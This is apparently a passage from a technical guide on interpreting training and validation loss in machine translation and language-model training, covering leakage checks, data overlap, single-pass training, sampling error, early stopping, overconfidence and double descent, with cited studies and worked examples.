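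If the loss falls, the weights are updating, but the model may still be learning the wrong task. A decoder that can see the tokens it is meant to predict will pass this test easily, since copying is simpler than translating. The model should therefore also translate the batch from the source sentences alone, and its output should match the references in the original file. A decoder with this fault will typically repeat tokens, and a model trained on targets overwritten with the source sentences will produce the source language.

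Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, inserted 1,411 bugs into 103 working models to measure how many would be missed by testing whether a model can overfit one batch. The test detected 24% of the bugs. It caught 89% of the cases in which the learning rate was zero, but none in which the model ignored its attention mask. The test only required the loss to fall by 10% within 100 updates, so requiring a loss near zero might catch more bugs.

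A larger version of the test also covers long sentences and padding. *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026) recommends training on about 1,000 examples for 5,000 to 10,000 updates, then checking that the output is near-perfect when the model generates text on its own. The forum user had the right number of sentences but far too few updates.

One check is to give the model the source of the next sentence in the list, while keeping each reference and its teacher forcing unchanged. The loss should rise sharply on both training and validation data. As a rough guide, the decoders that Bugliarello and colleagues trained without a source had more than twice the loss of their translation models.

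If the loss barely changes and is close to zero, the decoder is probably copying leaked targets. If changing one reference token in the decoder input makes the model's prediction for that token change to match, the target is leaking. If the loss barely changes but is high, the model is predicting the target language without using the source. The encoder may be disconnected, or the program may have paired the sentences wrongly. Gwardys reviewed real bugs, including one where a program shuffled inputs and labels independently. In translation, this would pair each source with a random reference, and both curves could level off close together.

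The test can miss the forum program's overwritten target, because a model that has learned to repeat its source will also have a much higher loss when the source is wrong. Converting the token numbers back into text just before they enter the model would expose that fault.

Researchers can check for overlap by comparing the source and target sides separately, after normalising case, punctuation and spacing, and then looking for partial matches. In the hieroglyphic test set, Toutou and colleagues found 15 exact matches among the references, 16 after normalisation, and 25 when they counted every reference with at least 70% of its eight-character sequences in the training data.

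Training and validation data can share some wording without a leak. In the legal test set of *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, 27 of 218 source segments share an eight-token run with the training data, which the paper attributes to standard legal phrases. If users will also translate such phrases, removing them all would make the validation set less realistic, so it is better to report the loss with and without them.

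When the data is split by document or date, each document and all its translations should be in either the training data or the validation data, not both. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) describes a split of this kind for 121,000 paragraphs of literature. If the validation loss is clearly higher than with a random split of sentences, documents shared between the training and validation data probably made the model look better under the random split, although the new validation documents may also be harder.

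Splitting by document can still leave copies on both sides of the split. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a language-model project on old Polish texts, held out 2,944 documents at random. In 51 of these, at least 90% of the five-word sequences also occurred in the training data. Some were newspaper issues listed under two catalogue numbers or books scanned by two libraries. The project moved held-out documents with at least 50% overlap to the training data and repeated the search until none remained. This took three rounds and moved 180 documents.

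Toutou and colleagues removed every sentence that came from the test documents from their training data, 28% of the total, and then continued training one model. BLEU on the 16 matching sentences fell only from 77.9 to 73.3, partly because eight of the references also occurred in other documents. But the model had already trained on the removed sentences, so BLEU might have fallen more if they had trained a new model from scratch.

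For a pretrained model, the safest test text is newer than all its training data. A large drop in performance from an old test set to a new one suggests contamination, though the new text may also be harder.

If the loss on clean validation sentences, those that don't overlap with the training data, is about the same as on the whole validation set, overlap doesn't explain why the training and validation curves stay close. If it is clearly higher, the clean loss is the one to plot. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports this comparison for Transformer-XL, a language model trained on news text. Its perplexity was 10.11 on validation examples with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.58 on the rest, a difference in loss of 0.85 nats. The official perplexity for the whole set was 21.77, which corresponds to a loss 0.08 nats lower than on the clean examples.

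Scoring both groups with a reference model, as in the previous section, would show whether overlapping sentences are simply easier. As a similar control, the 2021 paper compares models trained on another corpus before and after near-duplicates were removed. The smaller models had similar perplexity on unique validation text whether or not their training corpus had been cleaned. On validation text that had near-duplicates in the original training data, those trained on the cleaned corpus did significantly worse, because most of the advantage of training on the original corpus had come from seeing copies of that text.

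## Reading a small gap: what it shows and what it leaves open

Suppose the same program scores a fixed checkpoint on the training and validation sets, and the validation set contains no copies of training text. A small loss gap then supports only the conclusion that, on average per token and given the correct preceding tokens, the model predicts new text from the same sources about as well as its training text.

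A small gap between training and validation loss means that most of what the model learned from the training pairs carries over to similar pairs. But the gap measures only the difference between the two losses, so it can be small even when both are high.

### Why a poor model can have a small gap

An untrained network has practically no gap, and a model that has learned something useful can have a very small one and still be poor. These two models are invented:

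| | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 7.5 |
| Model B | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 5.5 |

Choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the worse one, model A. Model B's gap is 20 times as large, but its validation loss is 0.32 nats lower, so it typically gives a reference token in new text about 38% more probability.

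The validation loss is the training loss plus the gap, so the gap alone cannot rank two models. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* that even exact training errors do not help if one knows only which gap is larger. Going from model A to model B lowers the training loss by 0.70 nats and widens the gap by 0.38, so the validation loss falls by 0.32 nats.

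Model A may have too few parameters or too much dropout, or its training may have stopped too early. The practical test is to train a larger model, or the same model for longer. If the validation loss falls, model A was underfitted.

More data also narrows the gap. According to *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012), training error and generalisation error approach each other as the number of examples grows, so long as the model's capacity stays limited. In *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) regard 41 million English–French pairs, or 26 million English–Chinese pairs, as few enough relative to their models' parameters to make overfitting likely. They regard 2 billion English–German pairs from the web as enough to make it unlikely. With that much data, both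 good and bad models of the sizes they tested would probably have small gaps.

### When every batch is new

Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only once. The logged training loss and the validation loss then agree, however good or bad the model is, because both are measured on text the model has not yet trained on.

Let wₜ be the weights just before update t. They depend on the earlier batches, but not on batch t. If batch t is an independent random draw from the population of sentence pairs, then

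expected loss on batch t, given wₜ = L(wₜ)

where L(wₜ) is the average loss of those weights over the whole population. Until the update happens, batch t is in effect a small validation set. A real validation set from the same population also has an expected loss of L(wₜ). The expected difference between the two is therefore zero for any weights at all, provided that the software scores both in the same way.

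Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, uses this argument to explain why large language models show little overfitting in pretraining. The gradient from a new batch is likewise an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, so single-pass training optimises the population loss directly. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* made the same observation in 2012. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) goes further and concludes that overfitting does not occur in one-epoch training and that regularisation, such as dropout, only slows training down.

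The derivation shows that each update points in the right direction on average, but a single update can still raise the loss, for example if the learning rate is too high. Aitchison also notes that a model that is overfitted at the start may still be overfitted after a little more training. This could matter when fine-tuning an existing model for a single epoch.

In a single-pass run, two coinciding curves are weak evidence about the model, since a bad model would produce them too. A visible gap is more informative because it suggests that the software scores the two sets differently, that the validation text comes from a different population, or that the batches are not independent draws. Near-copies in the training corpus break this independence, because the model has in effect already trained on the sentence. An unshuffled corpus does too: if the last million training pairs are film subtitles,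 the training loss logged at the end of the run is the loss on subtitles.

The equality holds only for the loss before the update. Once the model has trained on a batch, its loss on that batch may be lower than on new text, so the re-evaluated training loss can reveal a gap that the logged loss cannot. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured this by scoring finished language models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on their own training batches in the original order.

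The finished models did about as well on early batches as on unseen text, because later updates had overwritten what the models learned from those batches. They did better on some later batches, though not always the last ones. In one 610-million-parameter model, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum after 70% of training. The finished model's loss was lowest on batches from before the drop and higher on those after it, while the ordinary training curve kept falling to the end. The dip in the finished model's loss across batches was shallower in models trained on more tokens per parameter.

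For a translation model trained in a single pass, the training sample for re-evaluation should come from the whole run. A sample from only the first few thousand updates could have a gap of nearly zero because the model has forgotten those sentences.

The gap also tends to be small in very large models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives an upper limit on the per-token gap for models whose training data grows in step with their parameters. The limit falls as the models grow, partly because their loss varies less from token to token. Very strong models and models that have learned nothing should therefore both have small gaps.

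### When sentences repeat

From the second epoch on, the weights already depend on the sentences in each batch, so the derivation no longer applies. The logged training loss then tends to fall below the population loss.

Sometimes the change is visible as a step in the training curve. Just before the end of the first epoch, the curve shows the loss on sentences that are new to the model. Just after, it shows the loss of almost the same model on sentences it has already trained on once. If the software reshuffles the data between epochs and doesn't smooth the curve too much, the height of the step is a rough estimate of the loss gap at that point.

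Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, report steps like these. They fine-tuned a language model with about 3 billion parameters to describe what a protein does, given its amino-acid sequence. Over three epochs the losses changed as follows:

| | Training loss | Validation loss | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the record | 1.004 | 0.997 | −0.007 |
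| End of training | 0.290 | 0.470 | 0.180 |

The training and validation losses were almost identical when they were highest, and the validation loss had more than halved by the time the curves separated. The final gap may be too small, because the researchers removed duplicate sequences but otherwise split the data at random. Related proteins can have very similar sequences and descriptions, so the split could have left near-copies in both the training and validation sets.

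A staircase in the training loss does not by itself show whether the model is still improving on new text. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) describes the same sharp drops at the start of each epoch alongside a rising validation loss.

Translation training usually involves many epochs, even with millions of sentences. In a forum thread, *Early stopping parameters for default transformer config*, a user had trained a Transformer on 5 million sentences for 170,000 updates and asked whether it could be overfitting. The reply was that it couldn't, because the dataset was large, shuffled and presumably diverse, and the model used dropout in every layer. These all reduce the risk, but if each update used about 1,000 sentence pairs, which is a guess, the model had gone through the corpus about 34 times. The single-pass argument would then not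 apply, and only a held-out measure could settle the question. The user reported that BLEU was still rising slowly, which is better evidence against overfitting than the size of the dataset.

A gap that opens up over many epochs need not mean that repetition has done any harm. To find that out, one would have to compare the model with another that had received new data at every update. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, did this for image classifiers. They split the test error in an unusual way:

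test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + difference between the two

One network trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 images, while an identical network trained for one epoch on 5 million images, with the same settings and number of updates. No real dataset of the right kind was large enough, so the researchers generated 6 million synthetic images and labelled them with an existing classifier.

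They compared the two networks' soft error, which is one minus the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Until the first network fitted its training images almost perfectly, the two had similar soft errors on test images, even though the second had trained on 100 times as many different images. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the final results were often within 3% of each other. The first network could have a large gap between training and test error and still do about as well on new images as the second. A larger training set helped mainly by letting the network train for longer before it fitted that set almost perfectly.

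This supports model B over model A, but there are two reasons for caution in applying it to translation. First, the experiments covered only image classification, and Nakkiran and colleagues found bigger differences when the training set was small, when the images were not randomly changed, and when test error did not fall steadily (as in double descent, where it falls, rises and falls again). Second, translation curves usually show cross-entropy, and in one of their networks the two versions' cross-entropy on test data moved far apart even though their soft errors stayed close. Repeated training had pushed the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1, so each mistake added a lot to the cross-entropy.

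A translation team with 5 million sentence pairs could run a small version of the experiment by training one model on 500,000 of them for ten epochs and another on all 5 million once, using the same settings and number of updates. If the two validation losses are close, repetition has done little harm, regardless of the gap between the first model's training and validation losses.

### How precisely 3,000 sentences measure the gap

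A validation set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different loss. Zhang and colleagues used 3,000 validation sentences for English–German and English–French, a typical number.

The sentence is a better unit than the token for estimating the error, because the tokens within a sentence tend to be easy or hard together. Let sentence i have nᵢ tokens and a total loss of sᵢ, and let L be the loss per token over the whole set. The sentence's deviation from what its length would predict is

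rᵢ = sᵢ − L × nᵢ

and for m sentences with an average length of n̄ tokens,

standard error of L ≈ (standard deviation of rᵢ) / (n̄ × √m)

Suppose the sentences average 25 tokens and the deviations have a standard deviation of 20 nats (both numbers are invented). The standard error is then 20 / (25 × 54.8) = 0.0146 nats, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.029 nats, on each side. Model A's validation loss of 2.02 therefore has an interval from about 1.99 to 2.05.

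The gap is less certain than either loss, because the training loss also has sampling error. If the training sample also contains 3,000 sentences with the same spread, the standard error of the gap is √2 × 0.0146 = 0.0207, and the interval extends 0.04 nats each way. Model A's gap of 0.02 could be from −0.02 to 0.06. Model B's gap lies between 0.36 and 0.44, so the difference between the two models is real.

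Adding training sentences would reduce the margin a little, but never below 0.029 nats, the part that comes from the validation set. With the 300 validation examples that Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko used, the same spread would give a margin of 0.09 nats for the validation loss alone. Their final gap of 0.18 would still be clearly above zero.

The difference between two checkpoints' losses on the same validation sentences can be measured much more precisely than either loss alone, because a hard sentence raises both. If the difference in total loss has a standard deviation of 4 nats per sentence after the same adjustment for length, its margin is about 0.006 nats. An improvement of 0.01 nats can therefore be real even though each loss is uncertain by 0.03. Subtracting a reference model's loss on each sentence can similarly make the estimate of the gap more precise, because it removes much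 of the variation in difficulty.

If the validation set consists of whole documents, the document is a safer unit than the sentence, because sentences on the same subject also tend to be easy or hard together. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used documents in *DOC2FRC* to compare translation systems by BLEU. They drew a random set of test documents with replacement, rescored both systems on it, and repeated this 10,000 times. This method, called the paired bootstrap, also works for losses. Neither this method nor the formula above accounts for the variation between training runs that start from different random weights.

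Choosing a checkpoint by its validation loss usually biases that loss only slightly. Suppose 20 checkpoints have the same true loss, and their measured losses differ only by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats. The lowest measured loss is then about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.004 nats, below the true loss. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar errors, so the real bias is even smaller.

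A large search over settings can bias the gap more. With 200 different training runs and a standard error of 0.005 nats in each validation loss, the lowest loss lies about 2.75 standard errors below the average, a bias of 0.014 nats. A true gap of 0.034 nats would then look like 0.02. The training loss is not used to select the model, so it has no similar bias to offset this one. Scoring the chosen model once on the test set removes the bias.

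### Whether smaller gaps go with better translations

Yang and colleagues tested directly whether measures that track the gap also track translation quality. They trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, varying four things:

- the number of training pairs, from 160,000 to 2.56 million;
- the learning rate, with eight values;
- the width of the network, from 256 to 1,024;
- the depth of the network, from four to eight layers.

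They defined the gap as BLEU on training data minus BLEU on test data. For each model they also calculated 28 measures that researchers had proposed as signs of good generalisation. Sixteen need only the network's weights, while the other 12 also use data. Some depend on how large the weights are or how far they have moved from their starting values. Others depend on the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues, which summarise how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions.

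Within each training run, they ranked the epochs by each measure and compared that ranking with the rankings by test BLEU and by the gap. The size-based measures generally tracked the gap well but often put the epochs in the wrong order for test BLEU. Several of the shape-based measures tracked test BLEU much better.

The gap between training and test BLEU often grows as test BLEU improves. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 20 BLEU on training text and 19 on test text, and a later one scores 35 and 28 (invented numbers). The gap has grown from 1 to 7, but test BLEU has risen by 9 points. The weights usually grow during training too, so measures of their size also increase. Anyone who treats a low value of either measure as a good sign will therefore prefer the early checkpoint, even though it translates worse.

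Reversing the rule would not be safe either, since Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies found the opposite relationship. In their own results, when they included models trained with very high learning rates, the trend across all models could be the opposite of the trend within each group. On 51 pretrained language models, shape-based measures mostly did better than size-based ones, but none ranked the models especially well. Such measures may be useful when no test data is available, but they are a poor substitute for it.

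In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model that fitted its training data more closely translated worse. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on documents divided into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. In one version, the model trained on each chunk in up to three formats: alone, with the preceding source chunk as context, and with the two preceding source chunks. Over two epochs it could therefore train on the same translation up to six times, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was overfitting.

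They scored the model on the test sets and on 24 training documents at checkpoints every fifth of an epoch. The scores on the training documents kept rising. On test documents from TED talks, the scores rose and then levelled off, with no visible sign of overfitting. On web novels, the test score dipped at the start of the second epoch while the training score rose slightly. The test score later stabilised. The researchers suggest that the return to chunks without context at the start of the epoch may have disrupted training.

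The level of the training scores was more revealing than the shape of the curves. On 320 chunks from the training data, the model scored about 97 BLEU, so it was reproducing the reference translations almost word for word. A second version, which trained on each chunk only once per epoch, scored 57. The table gives BLEU for both versions when they translate with two preceding chunks as context:

| Text | Three formats per chunk | One format per chunk |
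|---|---|---|
| Training chunks | 97.35 | 56.99 |
| TED talks, from English | 36.55 | 39.16 |
| TED talks, into English | 66.43 | 66.97 |
| Web novels, Chinese into English | 25.28 | 27.18 |

The version that scored 40 points higher on training text scored only 0.5 to 2.6 points lower on test text. The two versions also received different numbers of updates, so memorisation may not fully explain the lower test scores.

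In a further test, the researchers replaced the context of each test chunk with unrelated text from another document in another language. This lowered the second version's score by 1.6 to 10.6 BLEU points, but the first version's by only 0.7 to 2.8. The smaller drop suggests that the first version had largely stopped using the context and was translating from the chunk alone, which the researchers think may partly explain its weaker results.

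## Reading a rising validation loss: when to stop and when to continue

When a model trains on the same sentence pairs many times, its training loss keeps falling, but its validation loss often reaches a low point and then rises. Most people stop at the low point, which is the right choice if judged by loss alone, since later checkpoints give new reference translations less probability. But a later checkpoint may translate as well or better, because the loss can rise even while the model ranks the right word first more often.

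### Early stopping

Early stopping automates the decision. The developer chooses a validation measure, such as the loss or BLEU, and an interval between evaluations. The developer also sets a threshold for what counts as an improvement, and a patience, which is the number of evaluations without improvement that will end the run. At each evaluation, the software follows these steps:

1. Score the current checkpoint on the validation set.
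2. If the score beats the best so far by more than the threshold, save the checkpoint as the new best and reset a counter to zero.
3. If not, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, end training and go back to the saved checkpoint.

Suppose early stopping uses a patience of 3 and a threshold of 0.01 nats, and the validation losses are 1.80, 1.72, 1.70, 1.695, 1.71 and 1.70 (invented numbers). The third evaluation is the last that counts as an improvement, so training ends after the sixth. The software returns the third checkpoint, although the fourth had a slightly lower loss.

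Popel and Bojar (2018), in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, tried early stopping on English-to-Czech Transformers trained on 58 million sentence pairs. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied widely in training time and final BLEU. Getting the best results would have required a very large patience and a very small threshold.

Their BLEU curves hardly ever levelled off, let alone fell, but scores varied from one checkpoint to the next. When the improvement is this slow and noisy, early stopping can end a run by chance. If the underlying trend rises by 0.02 BLEU points per evaluation and one checkpoint happens to score 0.4 points above it, the trend needs 20 more evaluations to reach that score. Early stopping with a patience of five evaluations would probably end the run long before then.

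Popel and Bojar published whole learning curves instead of single scores. They also warn that comparing systems may be unfair if their training stopped at different stages.

Early stopping is more dependable when the loss has a distinct low point. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained language models on small amounts of repeated text. They then worked out where early stopping would have ended 174 of their runs, with an evaluation every 250 or 300 updates:

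| Patience | Runs in which it missed the lowest loss | Largest difference from the lowest loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.01 |

The right patience also depends on the interval between evaluations. In Shin and Kim's main runs, five evaluations covered 1,500 updates, or about three epochs. An epoch of Popel and Bojar's largest corpus took about 15 hours on eight GPUs, so five hourly evaluations would have covered a third of an epoch.

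### How repetition makes the loss rise

Two experiments from 2026 show how far the loss can rise when a language model trains repeatedly on a small corpus. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used filtered web text, and Shin and Kim used Korean web text. The losses from the two experiments are not comparable because the texts and vocabularies differ.

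| | Chen and colleagues | Shin and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 150 million parameters | 336 million parameters |
| Training text | 75 million tokens | 7.4 million tokens |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | 32 epochs |
| Lowest validation loss | 4.015, at epoch 16 | 4.89, at about epoch 5 |
| Afterwards | steady rise to the end | rise to 7.61 |

The last 84 of Chen and colleagues' 100 epochs only made the model worse, as measured by validation loss. Shin and Kim's model ended with a validation loss 2.73 nats above its minimum, so it typically gave the correct next token about a fifteenth of the probability that its best checkpoint did.

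Validation loss probably reached its low point earlier in Shin and Kim's run because the model was larger and had less training text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of diffusion language models also started rising earlier in larger models and later when there was more unique text. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens in any order instead of predicting from left to right.

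Shin and Kim also tested whether repetition causes the rise. They generated artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, which let them calculate the entropy exactly. When a model went through 2 million tokens about 65 times, its validation loss rose from its minimum by about 2.3 nats on the most predictable text and 5.4 on the least predictable. With 140 million tokens and the same settings, little text was repeated and the loss rose by at most 0.004 nats.

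One of these artificial texts had an entropy of 5.02 nats. The model's final training loss was 0.30, which it could reach only by memorising its training sample. Its final validation loss was about 10.0, worse than the 6.93 nats of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

Even so, the model retained the pattern in the text. Shin and Kim averaged its predictions over all the positions that followed the same token, and the averages were still fairly close to the true probabilities, with a divergence of 0.56 nats. Individual predictions must therefore have been far too confident, with errors that largely cancelled out when averaged.

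Gradually lowering the learning rate during training removed only 7 to 12% of the rise on Korean and Japanese web text. Both teams had more success with random-token replacement, which swaps some input tokens for random ones during training but keeps the original text as the target. When Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the tokens, the lowest loss fell from 4.015 to 3.841 and came at epoch 28 instead of 16.

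The benefit of such a method depends heavily on when one measures it. On Japanese web text, Shin and Kim's replacement lowered the final loss by 1.14 nats but the run's lowest loss by only 0.09. Comparing final checkpoints can therefore mostly measure how badly each model has overfitted. If early stopping will choose the checkpoint, the relevant comparison is between the lowest losses.

### How loss and accuracy can rise together

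The loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the reference token, while accuracy depends only on whether that token comes first. In this invented example, two checkpoints of one model predict the same ten tokens:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tokens ranked first | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Probability of each of those tokens | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Probability of each other reference token | 0.2 | 0.01 |
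| Loss (nats per token) | 0.95 | 1.42 |

The later checkpoint predicts one more token correctly, but its loss is 0.47 nats higher. Its three errors account for 1.38 of the 1.42 nats, because it gave the correct token a probability of only 0.01 each time, a loss of 4.6 nats per token. If it had made the same predictions with less confidence, giving the correct token a probability of 0.8 in the seven cases it got right and 0.1 in the other three, its loss would have been 0.85 nats, lower than the earlier checkpoint's.

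To see how much of a real rise comes from overconfidence, the developer can divide the model's raw scores by a number above 1 before converting them into probabilities. This makes every prediction less confident but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. The developer can choose the divisor that gives each checkpoint the lowest loss on one half of the validation set, then compare the checkpoints' losses on the other half. If the later checkpoint now has the lower loss, it was overconfident but had not become worse at ranking tokens.

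### Task scores that improved while the loss rose

Ni and colleagues observed this effect in the ordinary left-to-right language models they trained for comparison. One had a billion parameters and was trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. In a multiple-choice test, such a model's answer is the option with the lowest loss. After the validation loss began to rise, the loss on the correct answers rose too, but the loss on the wrong answers rose faster.

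For example, the loss on the correct answer might rise from 20 nats to 26 while the loss on a wrong answer rises from 22 to 31. The model now predicts both answers less well, but the gap in favour of the correct one has grown from 2 nats to 5. Scores on the tests could therefore keep improving until the end of training.

Results were less favourable for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. Its validation loss began to rise early, and its scores on programming tests typically got worse later. Ni and colleagues suggest that overconfidence does little harm on tokens that do not matter to the task. They also note that performance falls with enough repetition, as in runs that used half a billion tokens 192 times.

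Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found an even larger effect when they fine-tuned pretrained language models on long worked solutions. Every model received 51,200 updates with one example each, but the number of different examples varied. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions:

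| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For Olmo3-7B, the loss on 1,000 held-out solutions rose substantially with the number of epochs, while accuracy more than doubled and then stayed level. Early stopping on that loss would have lost most of the gain in accuracy. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its solutions, since an unfinished solution has no answer to mark. The model finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32.

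The two Qwen models did get worse with more repetition, the smaller one sooner. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend tracking how often the model's top prediction matches the next token in its training data, because the gains ended at about the point where this reached 100%. For Qwen3-4B, the best result in the table came at 96%, so waiting for 100% could mean stopping slightly late.

These experiments cover multiple-choice questions, short programs, and problems whose answers a program can check. In these tasks, a worked solution can contain odd phrasing as long as the final answer is right, but a reader of a translation depends on every sentence, and one confident mistake in a name or a negation can spoil the translation. The loss can also overstate the harm in translation, because it penalises a model for giving a good paraphrase a higher probability than the reference.

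Pretraining also matters. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities their models already had. A large language model fine-tuned for translation could benefit similarly, but a Transformer trained from random weights has none to bring out. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuned document translation, the version that had almost memorised its training text scored slightly lower on new text than the other. They tracked BLEU rather than the loss, so the experiment does not show what happens to translations as the loss rises.

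A developer can decide when to stop training a particular model by continuing for several epochs past the lowest validation loss, saving the checkpoints, and using each one to translate the validation sentences from the source alone. The developer then chooses the checkpoint with the best translation scores. This comparison is especially useful because different groups of tokens can reach their lowest loss at different times, and because early stopping can end training too soon for the model to do well on tests that combine familiar words in new ways.

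Testing the output also protects against the opposite mistake, which is to continue because a curve looks healthy. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, took a speech recogniser that already worked well and trained it further. For each recording, the recogniser produced 16 possible transcripts. The new training target was an equal mix of the most accurate of these and the human transcript. Novosad measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the human transcript, on 500 other recordings:

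| Update | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86% |
| 200 | 5.06% |
| 400 | 5.16% |
| 600 | 11.70% |
| 800 | 65.50% |

Over roughly the same period, the training loss fell from 23.8 to 10.3 nats. Speech recognisers of this type use a different loss, so these values are not comparable with the losses per token above. With a learning rate ten times lower, the error rate stayed within 0.06 percentage points of its starting value. Novosad could not tell whether the larger updates had moved the model out of a narrow range of good weights or had made it forget speech unlike the new training data.

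Novosad does not report validation loss, which might well have risen and given a warning, so the case shows only that training loss can fall during a collapse. The first increases in the error rate were small enough to be noise, but early stopping based on error rate would still have restored the original model.

### Double descent

The validation loss can also rise from one model to the next when a developer trains larger and larger models on the same data. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that, as model size increases, the test loss can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. This pattern, called double descent, occurred in both image classifiers and translation Transformers. The traditional explanation of the rise, that a model beyond a certain size overfits and anything larger will do worse still, does not account for the second fall.

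The peak comes where a model is only just able to fit its training data. To locate it, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure:

effective model complexity = the largest n for which the expected training error on n examples is at most ε

Here ε is a small number (they used 0.1), and in translation the error is the cross-entropy. A model can fit more examples if it is larger or trains for longer. If the complexity is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, they expect more complexity to improve the test result. If the two numbers are close, more complexity may make it worse.

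The proposed explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the data, including the errors, and fitting those errors distorts the rest of what it learns. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a good one. It is still unclear why training does this in deep networks.

In a blog post about the same work, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues illustrate this by fitting polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point swings wildly between them, but one of degree 1,000 passes through every point and stays close to the true curve. A reader pointed out that the large polynomial also fits badly if its terms are scaled differently. The authors agreed that the scaling matters, so size alone does not guarantee the second descent.

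Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, compared how image classifiers of different sizes fit their training data. In networks barely large enough to fit the data, slightly altering a training image changed the loss sharply. Large networks fitted the same images, including those with wrong labels, but their loss stayed low over a much wider range of alterations.

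Nakkiran and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers of different widths on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks and on 200,000 English–French pairs. They trained every model for 80,000 updates, with label smoothing of 0.1 and no dropout. On both datasets, the test loss fell, rose and fell again as the models became wider.

They also trained on smaller samples of the German–English data and found that, at some widths, a model trained on 18,000 pairs had a higher test loss than one trained on 4,000. More data generally lowers the loss, but it also moves the peak in test loss towards larger models, because more pairs are harder to fit. A model comfortably large enough to fit 4,000 pairs may be only just large enough to fit 18,000, which puts it at the peak.

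Most developers would not train a translation model on so little data for so long without dropout. OpenAI's research summary, *Deep double descent*, describes the effect as appearing without early stopping or regularisation. Either can keep a model from reaching the peak, which occurs when the model fits its training data almost perfectly. But regularisation does not always remove the effect. Nakkiran and colleagues still found it in image classifiers that they trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, on data with some wrong labels.

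They found no case in which more data hurt performance once they chose the best stopping point for each model. But in one set of image classifiers, double descent over model size remained even with the best stopping points.

*Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) describes a similar translation experiment with 4,000 German–English pairs, again without dropout. Double descent appeared over model width and batch size. Taking the best test result from any point in each run improved the results greatly, whereas changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. Because the best point was chosen using test results, early stopping on a separate validation set would probably gain a little less.

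If a larger translation model or corpus seems to make the validation loss worse, the developer should compare each run's best checkpoint rather than its last, and add dropout if there is none. A higher loss at one model size does not show that every larger model will also be worse.

Double descent can also occur over training time. In large image classifiers trained with partly wrong labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error fell, rose as the model came close to fitting all its training data, and then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the second low point could be lower than the first. When it was, early stopping would have missed the better model. In medium-sized models that could barely fit the data, the error fell and then rose without falling again, so stopping early was best.

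Neither their translation experiments nor their image classifiers trained without wrong labels showed a second fall over training time. Real translation corpora contain wrong pairs, so a second fall is conceivable. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the loss was still rising 84 epochs after its low point, and a translation developer has little reason to keep training through a long rise in the hope that the loss will fall again.

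## Looking beneath the average: single tokens and memorised sentences

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is the best only on average. The model may have predicted some kinds of token better several epochs earlier, and it may have memorised some training pairs, without either showing in the loss curves.

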